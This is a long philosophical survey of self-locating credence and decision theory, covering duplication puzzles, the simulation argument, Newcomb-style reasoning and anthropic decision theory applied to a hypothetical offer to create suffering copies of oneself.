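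Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Al has no reason to favour either answer, but denies that he should therefore give each 50%. Weatherson borrows a distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Someone asked about the price of copper in twenty years faces uncertainty, because he has no basis for any exact probability. We can represent uncertainty with a range of probabilities. Al can treat "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" alike by giving both the same range, say 20% to 80%, instead of 50% each.

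Weatherson uses a bet on a horse race to explain where the coma argument goes wrong. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, but knows nothing about the horses. At first, she thinks there is a one in six chance that the die landed on 2. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that the die landed on 2 only if the second horse won. Since she has no exact probability for the horse winning, she no longer has one for the die landing on 2. In the same way, the man who wakes alone learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al. If his credence in being Al ranged from 20% to 80%, his credence in heads should now range from about 3% to 31%. Weatherson argues that having no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads does not give him a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

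A defender of Elga can point out that Mack might have lost, so Jane learned something from his celebration, whereas someone with Al's memories was certain to wake. Weatherson doubts that Al's waking tells him so little, because Al will notice particular sensations and stray thoughts, and he doesn't know that these are unrelated to which man he is.

Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. Dr. Evil duplicates a woman called Morgan without end and writes a serial number in invisible ink on each Morgan's left leg. If every number is equally likely, each must have a probability of zero. But Morgan is certain to have some number, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and zeros can't. Dr. Evil then makes the Morgans immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and records the number of wipes on their right legs. If a Morgan learned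 her left number, she would be certain that her right number was larger, because only finitely many numbers are no larger than the left one. If she learned her right number instead, she would be certain that it was not larger. She doesn't strictly contradict herself, but she has to give up the natural idea that if every possible answer to a question would lead her to the same opinion, she should hold that opinion already.

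Neither argument reassures the payer much. Making ten copies raises no problems about infinity, and her uncertainty about who she is doesn't entitle her to assume that she is the original. Weatherson also mentions the view that a person's evidence is whatever she knows. On that view, the original could have evidence that a copy lacks, but the copy would think it had that evidence too.

### Heavier successors

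*Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) offers a reason why rationality might require no particular credences here. When we are unsure how a coin landed, our credences can reflect how someone tossed it, but no physical process assigns a person the role of original or copy. The machine produces a certain number of people, and once we have described them all, there are no further physical facts about which one is "me".

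Defenders of indifference often appeal to betting, because if a group of matching people all bet on the most likely role, more of them win. Adlam replies that a person who cares about her own winnings has no obvious reason to maximise the group's, and gives an example in which the group might prefer a different strategy. A machine makes five copies of a sleeping woman and destroys her body. The copies are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and spend a year in comas. Each copy's daily nutrition is proportional to her number, so they end up with very different masses. On waking, before she can notice her weight, each copy must bet on her own number. Since they are all in the same state, they make the same bet.

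If they want the greatest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of the five will then win. But they might care more about winnings that go to heavier people, perhaps because they think a bigger body means more enjoyment of the money. In that case, they should bet on 10 if the copy numbered 10 has more than twice the mass of a copy numbered 1. They would be acting as if they were most likely to be the heaviest copy. Adlam concludes that, in practice, these credences only reflect how much someone cares about each of the people she might be, and that rationality doesn't determine whom she should care about.

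This also gives Adlam a reply to Elga. When both men wake, Al is partly asking which of two people in the same world he is. If only one man wakes, the result of the coin toss settles who he is, and the probability of heads has a right answer. Adlam sees no reason to apply that answer when both are awake.

If Adlam is right, a payer can rationally be confident that she is the original, but she can just as rationally be confident that she is a copy. A self-interested payer might object that she wants to know whether she herself will be in pain in an hour, not which of the eleven to care about. If everyone in her position were confident of being the original, ten of the eleven would be wrong. Adlam could answer that counting errors in this way already gives each of the eleven the same importance. That is a fair reply to the claim that rationality requires the payer to be 91% sure she is a copy,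 but a copy who relied on it to believe she was the original would still be in pain.

### When the number of copies is uncertain

The indifference principle divides credence among people in one world. It doesn't tell the payer how to compare a world that contains copies with one that contains none. Two further assumptions do:

* **The self-sampling assumption:** a person should reason as if she were a random member of the group of relevant observers who actually exist.
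* **The self-indication assumption:** the fact that she exists is also a reason to favour possibilities in which there are more such observers, in proportion to their number.

Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin and makes ten copies of himself if it lands tails, but none if it lands heads. Everyone wakes in the same state, in identical rooms. Under self-sampling, heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the eleven people who exist after tails share the other half. Under self-indication, all twelve possibilities are equally likely.

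| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is the original | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Tails, and she is the original | 1/22 | 1/12 |
| Tails, and she is a copy | 10/22 | 10/12 |

She should therefore be about 45% confident that she is a copy under self-sampling, but 83% confident under self-indication.

Both assumptions have strange consequences. Under self-sampling, she would be 11/12 sure of heads after the operator told her that she is the original. This would hold even if he had only recorded her state and was about to toss the coin in front of her to decide whether to start any copies from the record. Under self-indication, the same news would return her to even odds, which seems right for a fair coin. But if tails produced a trillion copies, self-indication would make her practically certain of tails as soon as she woke.

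In a case from Weatherson, not knowing how many copies there will be makes it hard to estimate one's chance of being tortured. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him as he was before the roll, and tells them the same story. He rolls again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two more of each, and so on. Each Odysseus can reason that the next roll has a one in six chance of leading to his torture. But if the process stops with three Odysseuses, Dr. Evil tortures two of them, and if it stops with seven, he tortures four. Wherever it stops, he tortures more than half of the Odysseuses who ever lived, so indifference seems to put each one's probability of torture above a half. Weatherson takes this as evidence that indifference causes trouble even if the number of duplicates is only possibly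 infinite. It would be infinite only if the die never landed on 6, which has probability zero.

In the copying offer, the original's decision replaces the coin. If the payer thinks the original is equally likely to pay or refuse, the table shows her credences while she is undecided. If she supposes that the original has paid, she should be 10/11 sure that she is a copy under both assumptions. Her own choice is nearly as strong evidence, provided that copies usually choose as the original did. If each copy has a 99% chance of doing so and she finds that she has paid, she should be 91% sure that she is a copy under either assumption. If she finds that she has refused, her credence that she is a copy should be about 1% under self-sampling and 9% under self-indication. What she should do given these credences depends on her decision theory.

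### Does running simulations suggest that you are in one?

The same worry could apply to whole civilisations. In 2003 Bostrom argued that one of three things is probably true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors, almost all that could do so aren't interested, or we are probably living in such a simulation. The argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious, and that if the vast majority of people with experiences like ours are simulated, we probably are too. Greene reports in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that Bostrom divides his confidence roughly equally among the three options. But if we were about to switch on simulations of our own ancestors, that would be strong evidence against the first two options, which would leave the third. Greene agrees, and concludes that anyone who creates ancestor simulations should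 think that she already lives in one.

He illustrates this with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of variations on her past life. The program shuts down any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program. Margaret knows that an unsimulated Margaret finished the program, since this is true whether she is that Margaret or a simulation, but she doesn't know whether the unsimulated Margaret ran it. If she expects to run it for reasons that the unsimulated Margaret would share, she should infer that the unsimulated Margaret ran it, and that she herself is almost certainly in a simulation. If she expects not to run it for such reasons, she can infer that she is not in a simulation.

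Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, denies that finding or creating simulations must raise the odds that you are in one. He still argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, provided that the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in circumstances like ours is high on the assumption that we are unsimulated. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody will ever simulate people like you and a 10% chance that there will be a hundred simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is ten, and Thomas shows that the odds that you are simulated are then at least ten to one.

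His objection concerns what happens when you discover a laboratory that is running vast numbers of simulations, or are about to run them yourself:

1. The people inside those simulations are not you. If you live in a simulation, someone outside your world is running it, and the laboratory tells you little about that person.
2. The discovery raises the odds that you are simulated only if simulated people are more likely to make it than unsimulated people are.
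3. They may be less likely to make it, because most simulated worlds might contain no simulations of their own.
4. Even if all you know is that the laboratory *seems* to be running simulations, it is unclear why simulated people should see such laboratories more often.

Thomas gives an example in which the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs another 100. The 10,000 worlds at the bottom, about 99% of the 10,101 total, contain no simulations. If all the worlds have the same number of people and you know nothing about which one you are in, the odds are 10,100 to 1 that you are simulated. When you find the laboratory, you can rule out the 10,000 worlds at the bottom, and the odds fall to 100 to 1. You should still think you are simulated, but be less sure than before. If simulated worlds never contained simulations, you would know from the laboratory that you were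 in the unsimulated one.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that you should now compare yourself with everyone who seems to have found such a laboratory, simulated or not. Thomas accepts that comparison but sees no reason to expect a higher proportion of simulated people in this smaller group than in the larger one.

He also notes that the situation may be more complicated if the simulations contain duplicates of you, as in Dr. Evil's case. A story that Elga credits to the philosopher Hartry Field shows why. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences all come from a program labeled "Maintenance Man Dusts Brains in Vats". These brains also seem to themselves to be dusting brains and reading that label, so he has good reason to wonder whether he is one of them. He would have learned nothing about himself if the brains had been dreaming about the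 sea.

The uninformed copying offer resembles Field's story. By stipulation, every copy reads the offer, so reading it is no evidence that the payer is the original. Copies exist only if the original pays, so the payer's inclination to pay is evidence that they exist. Bostrom and Greene's conclusion therefore holds in the uninformed version, but because the copies match the payer, not because simulating people is in general a reason to suspect that one is simulated. Margaret's case is similar, although many of her simulated selves may never become programmers. Thomas's objection is much stronger for a whole civilisation. If simulators tend to stop their simulations before the inhabitants can start their own, as Greene thinks they might, then our being able to start one is evidence that nobody is simulating us.

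### When the suspicion disappears

A payer should suspect that she is a copy only if some copy could be in the state she is in as she chooses. If each copy's pain begins the moment it wakes, a payer reading the contract in comfort knows that she isn't a copy. She would also know this if the copies woke remembering her life only up to age twenty.

It doesn't matter whether the machine makes the copies before or after the original chooses. O'Leary's two wakings happen an hour apart, and he still can't tell which one he is in. In the uninformed version, the machine starts the copies only after the original has paid. But a payer can't conclude that she is the original because the copies don't exist yet, since a copy would think the same.

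The match doesn't have to be perfect either, because a difference between the original and the copies helps the payer work out which she is only if she knows what it indicates. Suppose the operator paints the eleven rooms different colours at random. The payer can see that her room is green, but this doesn't help her if she doesn't know the colour of the original's room. If she knows from the contract that the original's room is green, she can conclude that she is the original.

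In the informed version, the copies know what they are and that the contract is already signed, so none of them shares the state of mind of someone still deciding. The payer can therefore be sure that she is the original, apart from any general doubt about living in a simulation, and Elga, Weatherson and Adlam give her no reason to think otherwise. She may still wonder whether she will become one of the copies, but that is a separate question about personal identity over time.

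The operator could briefly revive the suspicion by copying her just after she signs and waiting a minute before telling the copies what they are. During that minute, eleven people would remember signing, and each would have reason to fear that she was a copy. But the suspicion would come too late to affect the decision. If she takes the copies to be other people, she can foresee this fear while deciding and know that she will not be one of the copies.

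## What do the decision theories tell the payer to do?

Causal and evidential reasoning both favour paying in the informed version of the offer, where the payer knows that she is the original, if she is self-interested and regards her copies as strangers. They disagree in the uninformed version. The simplest illustration is pallas's two-button game, from the LessWrong post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*.

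The post also states the payoffs in units of utility, which measure how good an outcome is for the player who gets it. The original gets 1 for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for pressing "not sim", while each of the thousand copies gets 0.2 and 0.1 for the same choices. The copies' buttons don't create anyone. As before, all the players are selfish and press the same button.

### Better for each player, worse on average

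A causal decision theorist doesn't need to know who she is. If p is her probability of being the original, the two buttons are worth

"sim": p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2

"not sim": p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.1

The difference is exactly 0.1, whatever p is. Decision theorists say that "sim" dominates "not sim", meaning that it is better in every situation she might be in. Since she can't change which player she is, she should press "sim".

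An evidential decision theorist who accepts the indifference principle should not press "sim". If she presses it, she is probably a copy, so her expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.20. If she presses "not sim", she expects the original's payoff of 0.9.

This argument doesn't need a thousand copies. Even with one, "sim" would be worth (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, still less than 0.9. An evidential theorist who shares Adlam's doubts about indifference could press "sim" only if she would still be more than 87.5% confident of being the original after pressing it.

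One commenter suspected that the evidential calculation was circular, because the payer's choice of button depends on the calculation, which depends on how likely she is to be a copy, which in turn depends on her choice. Another commenter pointed out that she can avoid the circle by working out the payoff for each button, assuming she presses it, and then comparing the results.

A third commenter said that preferring "not sim" felt like falling for Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. A hospital that takes the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than its rival even if it does better with both mild and severe cases. A patient should look at the figures for her own kind of case, because going to that hospital won't make her sicker. The causal theorist reasons the same way about the buttons, since pressing "sim" doesn't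 turn anyone into a copy. The evidential theorist can reply that a patient usually has some idea how ill she is, whereas the player's choice is her best evidence about which group she belongs to.

Other people might judge the buttons without asking which player they are. Someone who cares only about the original's body compares 1 with 0.9 and presses "sim". Someone who wants the greatest total welfare compares 1 + 200 = 201 with 0.9 and also presses it. Someone who wants the greatest average welfare among the players compares 201 / 1,001 ≈ 0.20 with 0.9 and refuses. The evidential theorist does the same calculation, but she divides by 1,001 because she doesn't know which player she is.

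The average also depends on who is counted. If a large outside population is included, adding a thousand people at 0.2 each raises the average when the outsiders have less than about 0.2 each and lowers it when they have more. An average utilitarian would therefore press "sim" in the first case and refuse in the second.

### When the copies suffer

Now suppose each copy gets −10 for pressing "sim" and −10.1 for pressing "not sim", while the original's payoffs stay the same. The table compares the two games.

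| What the player goes by | Mild game | Copies suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory, own payoff | "sim" is 0.1 better: press | "sim" is 0.1 better: press |
| The original's payoff alone | 1 against 0.9: press | 1 against 0.9: press |
| Evidential theory with indifference, own payoff | 0.20 against 0.9: refuse | −9.99 against 0.9: refuse |
| Average welfare of the players | 0.20 against 0.9: refuse | −9.99 against 0.9: refuse |
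| Total welfare | 201 against 0.9: press | −9,999 against 0.9: refuse |

Pressing "sim" now lowers total welfare, and it would do so even if the copies' suffering were far milder than agony. The original gains only 0.1 by pressing it, so a thousand copies' losses outweigh her gain once each copy's payoff falls just below −0.0001.

An average utilitarian would ordinarily oppose pressing. But if she counts outsiders, and everyone else in a large world were worse off than −10, she would have to create a thousand people in torment because they would raise the average. That is a good reason not to treat average welfare as a measure of what is right.

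The self-interested causal agent still presses "sim". So does every copy, because pressing spares it 0.1. None of them thinks she made a mistake, since her own choice only made her slightly better off.

An impartial causal agent has to consider what her choice does to everybody. If she is the original, pressing "sim" replaces 0.9 with −9,999, a loss of 9,999.9. If she is a copy, pressing gains 0.1 for her and affects nobody else. Pressing is therefore better only if

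0.1 × (1 − p) > 9,999.9 × p, or p < 0.00001

She should refuse unless her credence in being the original is below 1 in 100,000. Even if she were certain that the copies existed, indifference would put that credence at 1 in 1,001, a hundred times too high. Adding copies wouldn't help justify pressing, because the harm would grow about as fast as her chance of being the original fell.

The same threshold applies to a mostly selfish player who knows she is the original. If she presses, she gains 0.1 and the copies together lose 10,000. She should refuse if she gives their welfare more than a hundred-thousandth of the weight she gives her own.

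In the uninformed copying offer, a copy suffers the same hour whatever it answers. The causal case for paying is therefore weaker than in the game, because it depends entirely on the chance that the payer is the original. Paying is worth p × $900 to her, so she should pay if p is above zero. She will pay while about 91% confident that she is about to spend an hour in severe pain. She will see that pain as bad luck, since refusing could not have prevented it if she was a copy.

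An evidential payer who would give $5,000 to avoid an hour of the pain should regard having paid as very bad news, because she would then have a one-in-eleven chance of gaining $900 and a ten-in-eleven chance of the pain, an expected loss of about $4,460. She should accept only if she would endure an hour of severe pain for less than $90.

### A decision that undermines itself

Commenters on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* suggested reversing the copies' payoffs in the mild game, so that a copy gets 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim". Pressing is still better for the original, but refusing is now better for a copy, so a self-interested causal agent should press only if she thinks she is more likely than not to be the original.

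Whichever choice the payer expects to make, she has a reason to make the other one. If she expects to press, the copies exist and she is almost certainly one of them, so she should refuse. If she expects to refuse, there are no copies, so she is the original and should press.

She could settle only if she were exactly 50% confident of being the original. If each player uses a private randomising device that presses "sim" with probability q, when she has that confidence depends on how she compares worlds with different numbers of players.

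Under self-indication, she weights each possible world by the number of players in it. The world with copies gets a weight of 1,001q and the world without them gets 1 − q, which add up to 1 + 1,000q. Exactly one player in each world is the original, so the originals' share of the total weight is

p = 1/(1 + 1,000q)

This equals 1/2 when q is 0.001.

Under self-sampling, the number of players doesn't affect how likely each world is. She is the original for certain if there are no copies, and with probability 1/1,001 if there are, so

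p = (1 − q) + q/1,001

This equals 1/2 when q is 1,001/2,000, or about 0.5.

The number of copies she creates therefore depends on which view of self-locating belief she accepts. She creates an average of one per game if she accepts self-indication and about 500 if she accepts self-sampling.

At the balance point, both buttons are worth 0.55 to the causal theorist. She would be certain of 0.9 if she could stick to "not sim", but she can't, because once she is sure she will press it, she is also sure that pressing "sim" would get her 1. The evidential theorist presses "not sim" because she values it at 0.9 and "sim" at about 0.10.

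The instability has worse results when the copies suffer. If a copy got −10 for "sim" and −9.9 for "not sim", the differences between the buttons would be the same, and so would the balance points. But both buttons would then be worth −4.5 to the causal agent, and she would create as many copies as in the mild version, all of them in agony.

### Is refusing just a way of managing the news?

Causal theorists object that the evidential player gives up 0.1 merely to avoid bad news. One commenter on pallas's game compared pressing "sim" to destroying the evidence for global warming, arguing that it changes what the player expects but not what happens to her. The sceptic made the same comparison about simulated afterlives.

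This comparison is unfair to evidential decision theory. A woman deciding whether to destroy a climate report uses everything she knows, including what the report says. Given that evidence, a catastrophe is just as likely if she destroys the report, so she has no evidential reason to destroy it. She also has no evidential reason to take a pill that would convince her that all is well. In pallas's game, however, pressing "sim" is evidence that the player is a copy, even given everything the player already knows.

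*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives a better version of the objection. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory after the first. Nine times in ten, the light is green if the coin landed heads and red if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red. He is certain he would make the same choice every time he saw red, and he sees red now.

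If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that his captors will torture him. But if he is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, because rigging the device adds as many red lights when the coin landed heads as when it landed tails. In a version where the brightness of the light also varies, his probability of torture falls to about 87%. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay if he dreads torture enough. But the coin has already landed, and the captors torture men who pay exactly as often as men who don't.

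The lights vary in brightness to avoid a technical objection. Some philosophers hold that seeing red now should tell John only that at least one of the lights is red. On that view, his probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so an evidential theorist would keep the dollar. When the two lights always differ in brightness, John can't have the same experience twice, so the objection doesn't apply.

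Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that evidential decision theory mismanages the news. If they are right, the evidential argument against pressing "sim" is much weaker. Refusing to press it still might not be a mistake, because the original's choice determines whether a thousand people suffer, whereas John's payment changes nothing about the torture.

Evidential theorists often defend themselves by asking their critics, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with more money. In pallas's mild game, who ends up richer depends on whom one counts. Among originals, those who press leave with 1 and those who refuse leave with 0.9. Among all players, those who press average 0.20 and those who refuse average 0.9.

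This average over players measures something that matters to someone, because the players are different people with different fates. A causal theorist might compare it with an average over red lights, which makes paying look good in John's case, but the red lights are moments in the life of one man, who has the same fate at each of them.

A self-interested original can still object that by refusing, she gives up 0.1 to spare people she doesn't care about. The objection only works if she can tell herself apart from the copies, and she can't do that while she is choosing.

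Functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories, treats the two cases differently because it evaluates a choice by what the output of the agent's decision procedure affects. John's procedure has no influence on the coin, so he should keep his dollar. In pallas's game, the output determines how many players there are and what each of them gets, so a player could refuse because of the output's effects rather than what it is evidence for. But she would first have to know whose payoffs to count.

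### Whose payoff is "mine"?

Several commenters thought the game was badly defined. One argued that identical agents can't have different utility functions, and that a utility function should score the whole history of the world without referring to the observer. If all the players share a function that adds up their payoffs, pressing "sim" in the mild game scores 201 and the puzzle disappears. Another replied that a selfish function has to score a history together with a position in it, so the same history can be good for one player and bad for another.

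Objectors said that an agent with such a goal would have reason to change it before being copied. Suppose D wants to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine. If his goal is "I am king", his copy D2 will try to take the throne for itself. D would do better to change his goal beforehand to "D is king", so that D2 will help him. But D may worry that he will come out of the machine as D2 and then spend his life trying to make someone else king.

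Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains how identical agents can want different things. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" and still fight on opposite sides of a war, because "my" refers to different countries. Likewise, identical players can all want everything for themselves and disagree about which outcome is best. Their preferences therefore aren't contradictory, but a player who doesn't know what "me" refers to still can't tell which outcome she wants.

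In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. They give different results in pallas's game:

* **An agent that cares about its own future perceptions.** It has to estimate which player's perceptions it will have, so the dispute between causal and evidential theory remains.
* **An agent with a fixed description of itself built into its goals.** If the description picks out the original's body, every player presses "sim" for the original's sake, even if the copies suffer.
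* **An agent that starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made it.** All the players have seen the same screen, so while choosing it cares about all of them. If it adds up their welfare, it presses in the mild game and refuses when the copies suffer.

Wei Dai points out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so the fixed description doesn't explain human selfishness. The problem with the other two designs is that the agents would want to change themselves. As in the case of copy A and the torture button, an egoist about to be copied would want one copy to put the other first when the other has more to gain, but that copy wouldn't.

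An artificial agent might respond by freezing its present values. Wei Dai suggests that a person could instead decide that letting observations narrow her concern was a mistake, and return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. A payer who did this would become impartial and refuse to pay, for her copies' sake.

### Anthropic decision theory

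Armstrong asks which decision would be best, without first working out how likely each player is to be the original. He starts from a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a machine makes one woman, called Beauty. If it lands tails, the machine makes two, in identical rooms. Each woman can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks what is the most she should pay for it.

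Whatever price x she accepts, any copy will accept too. If the women care about their total winnings, buying loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails. The expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so they should buy for anything less than £2/3. If they care about their average winnings, the gain after tails is only 1 − x, the expected gain is ½ − x, and they should pay up to £1/2. The only probability in either calculation is the coin's.

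Armstrong avoids self-locating probabilities because they don't determine a decision by themselves. Suppose Beauty cares about her copy's winnings as much as her own. If she is a causal theorist who accepts self-indication, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts only her own coupon. If she is an evidential theorist who accepts self-sampling, she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts both coupons. She pays up to £2/3 for a coupon in either case, so nobody could tell from her bids which theories she accepts.

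To extend the idea to agents who aren't identical, Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if it is true whenever both agents believe it. Identical agents choose alike whatever they believe, so a linking that says they will choose alike is self-confirming, and one that says they will choose differently is not. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probability of each world.

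A causal theorist will object that Beauty's choice has no effect on her copy's choice. Armstrong answers that even a causal theorist would want her future copies to reason this way, and that someone who could commit to this before the copying would do so.

In pallas's game, the choices are linked, so everyone presses the same button. Either the original and a thousand copies all press "sim", or the original refuses and no copies are made. A player who cares about the total should press "sim" in the mild game and refuse when the copies suffer, while one who cares about the average should refuse in both. These results match the table, but the player reaches them without estimating her chance of being a copy.

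Armstrong also considers a case in which one of two agents, chosen at random, can pay $Y to add a third. The third agent's presence is worth $1 to each of them. If they care about one another's cash, adding the agent is worth 1 − Y. If each cares only about her own cash, Armstrong values it at 1 − Y/3, because one of the three agents will have paid. At a price of $2, only the selfish agents would add the third agent.

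The selfish calculation divides the cost by three, although the newcomer didn't exist in time to pay. If only the first two agents shared the risk of paying, the selfish value would be 1 − Y/2, and they would be indifferent at a cost of $2. So this kind of selfish reasoning can make a purchase look cheaper by spreading its cost over the people it creates.

This is worrying if the newcomer suffers. Suppose adding the third agent costs nothing, but the newcomer suffers a harm worth $2. By the same arithmetic, the selfish agents value the addition at 1 − 2/3, or about 33 cents, so they add the newcomer. They refuse the copying offer only because ten of the eleven people in it suffer. If one copy suffered and nine had a pleasant afternoon, they might well accept.

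### The dispute over selfish preferences

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) noticed that a selfish Beauty has the same prospects as one who cares about the average. The selfish Beauty loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, whatever her copy gets. He argued that agents who face the same worlds, choices and payoffs should decide alike, so she should also pay up to £1/2.

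Another LessWrong contributor, Manfred, objected that this makes her price depend on how the possible women are divided among worlds, which he thought shouldn't matter to a selfish woman. Suppose there is a second coin, and the machine makes nobody if the coins land heads-tails and one woman otherwise. There are still three positions a woman might be in, one if the first coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, but no two women ever share a world. Someone who averages within each world now has an expected gain of ½ − ¾x from the coupon, so she should pay up to £2/3.

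Armstrong answered that the number of people in a world matters a great deal to someone who averages over them. He narrowed his principle to compare only problems with the same number of people in each world. Manfred replied that Beauty could also give the tails world twice the weight of the heads world when she combines them, which would raise her price in the first problem to £2/3. The decisions, probabilities and payoffs would be the same under either weighting, so they don't determine which weights she should use.

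Wei Dai asked what happens when a selfish Beauty learns where she is. Suppose the woman made after heads always wakes in Room 1, and the two made after tails wake in Rooms 1 and 2. Somebody tells Beauty that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before hearing this, she would plan to pay up to 2/3 of a dollar, because after tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she will pay only up to 1/2 of a dollar. Unless she keeps to her earlier plan, her preferences change in a way that a trader could exploit. Armstrong accepted that selfish agents have this problem.

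Wei Dai also described a case without any copying. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. You hear "heads". Intuitively, you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin landed heads. Wei Dai thought that Armstrong's rule gave 50 cents, because it averages over the people who might be you, those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, they gain an average of 1 − x after heads, and the one person who heard "heads" loses x after tails.

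Armstrong averaged over all 100 people and got 99 cents. Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had counted only the people who might be Beauty in the Room 1 case, so he couldn't now include everybody. Armstrong tentatively answered that a restricted average must also reflect how much more often people hear "heads" when the coin has landed heads. Without some such correction, Wei Dai's objection is serious. In an infinite universe, every possible misleading experience happens to somebody, so an agent who followed the uncorrected rule would never change her bets in response to evidence.

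In the 2017 paper, Armstrong no longer gives selfish agents a single price. He supposes that after heads the machine makes either Beauty or an otherwise identical woman called Snow White, with equal probability, and that after tails it makes both. A physically selfish Beauty gives no value to a world where only Snow White exists, so buying the coupon is worth

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

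and she pays up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about Snow White if Snow White exists in her place, but not if both of them exist. She loses x in either heads world, so she pays only up to £1/2. In a footnote Armstrong remarks that "selfishness is not a stable concept", because agents who could redefine their own selfishness would have a reason to.

The distinction also matters in pallas's game. Suppose a player gives herself an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people who could take part. If she is physically selfish, "not sim" is worth 0.9/1,001, or about 0.0009, because she probably wouldn't exist. Pressing is worth 0.20 in the mild game and −9.99 when the copies suffer, so she should press only in the mild game. If she is psychologically selfish, "not sim" is worth 0.9, so she should not press in either game. Both kinds of selfish player should therefore refuse when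 the copies suffer, whereas someone who cares only about the original should press.

One commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* tried to handle the game by separating how likely you are to be a particular person from how much you exist. Making copies lowers your probability of being any one of them, but doesn't make you exist any less. The commenter had planned to choose the best policy for whoever the player probably was, but found that in this game the probability depends on the choice. A player can decide as though she controlled the output of her own reasoning, but she still has to determine who the outcome should be best for.

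Manfred returned to the subject in a January 2015 post, *Treating anthropic selfish preferences as an extension of TDT*. TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory. Any such extension has to define who counts as "me" under each possible output. If "me" always means the original, the player should press even when a thousand copies will suffer. If it means a random member of whichever group the output creates, she should refuse even in the mild game. So two timeless decision theorists could agree on what each button will do and still disagree about which one is in their interest to press.

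## Can suffering copies buy the payer a better future?

So far, the payer has had a reason to refuse if she suspects she might be a copy, because the lives of the copies in the offer end badly. She might welcome the possibility of being a copy if their lives ended well. Some writers have argued along these lines that creating minds that suffer for a while, or that remember suffering, could improve a person's prospects.

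### Heaven for simulated people

The LessWrong post *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* (2015) works out the plan for simulated lives with afterlives in some detail. The simulated people would be new individuals, not copies of anyone, in a world that looks like ours. When one of them died, the simulation would move her into a long and pleasant second stage, where she would rejoin everyone who had died before her. The argument goes roughly as follows:

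1. A civilisation like ours will be able to simulate k lives for every unsimulated one. Each will contain ordinary suffering, followed by a happy afterlife.
2. Nobody in the first stage can tell whether she is simulated.
3. If such lives exist in that proportion, anyone living an ordinary-looking life should give a probability of k/(k + 1) to being in one.
4. Our decision to create them would be evidence that people like us, one level up, made the same decision and created us.
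5. So if we commit ourselves to the plan, we should become more confident of an afterlife. The stronger the evidence, the closer our credence should come to k/(k + 1).
6. A long enough afterlife is worth far more than the plan would cost us, so we should commit ourselves.

The post gives only illustrative credences, which are lower than this formula suggests. In its example, someone who has just learned of Bostrom's simulation argument is 1% confident that she is simulated. Her confidence rises to 50% when humanity switches its simulations on, and to 60% when there are trillions of them. It reaches 95% only if nearly all the simulated worlds run simulations of their own.

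Even if the formula is right, the suffering grows much faster than the benefit. The first simulated life for each unsimulated one raises the credence from zero to a half. The tenth adds less than one percentage point and the hundredth about a hundredth of a point, yet each contains as much illness and grief as the first. For a population of eight billion, raising the credence from 90% to 99% would require another 720 billion simulated lives.

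### Why building heavens might not help the builders

A commenter objected that whether our world is simulated is already settled, so nothing we build can change it. The same reasoning leads causal decision theorists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The post's author took no side on that problem, but replied that many people take one box, and that some of them will want to build heavens in the hope of living in one. Even two-boxers should therefore be more confident of an afterlife, since similar people may have built our world.

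That reply gives a self-interested causal theorist some comfort but no reason to pay. If she has an afterlife, it is because of what somebody else did before she was born, so she can keep her money and be just as hopeful. Only someone who reasons evidentially, or who chooses a policy for everyone in her position, could have a self-interested reason to contribute.

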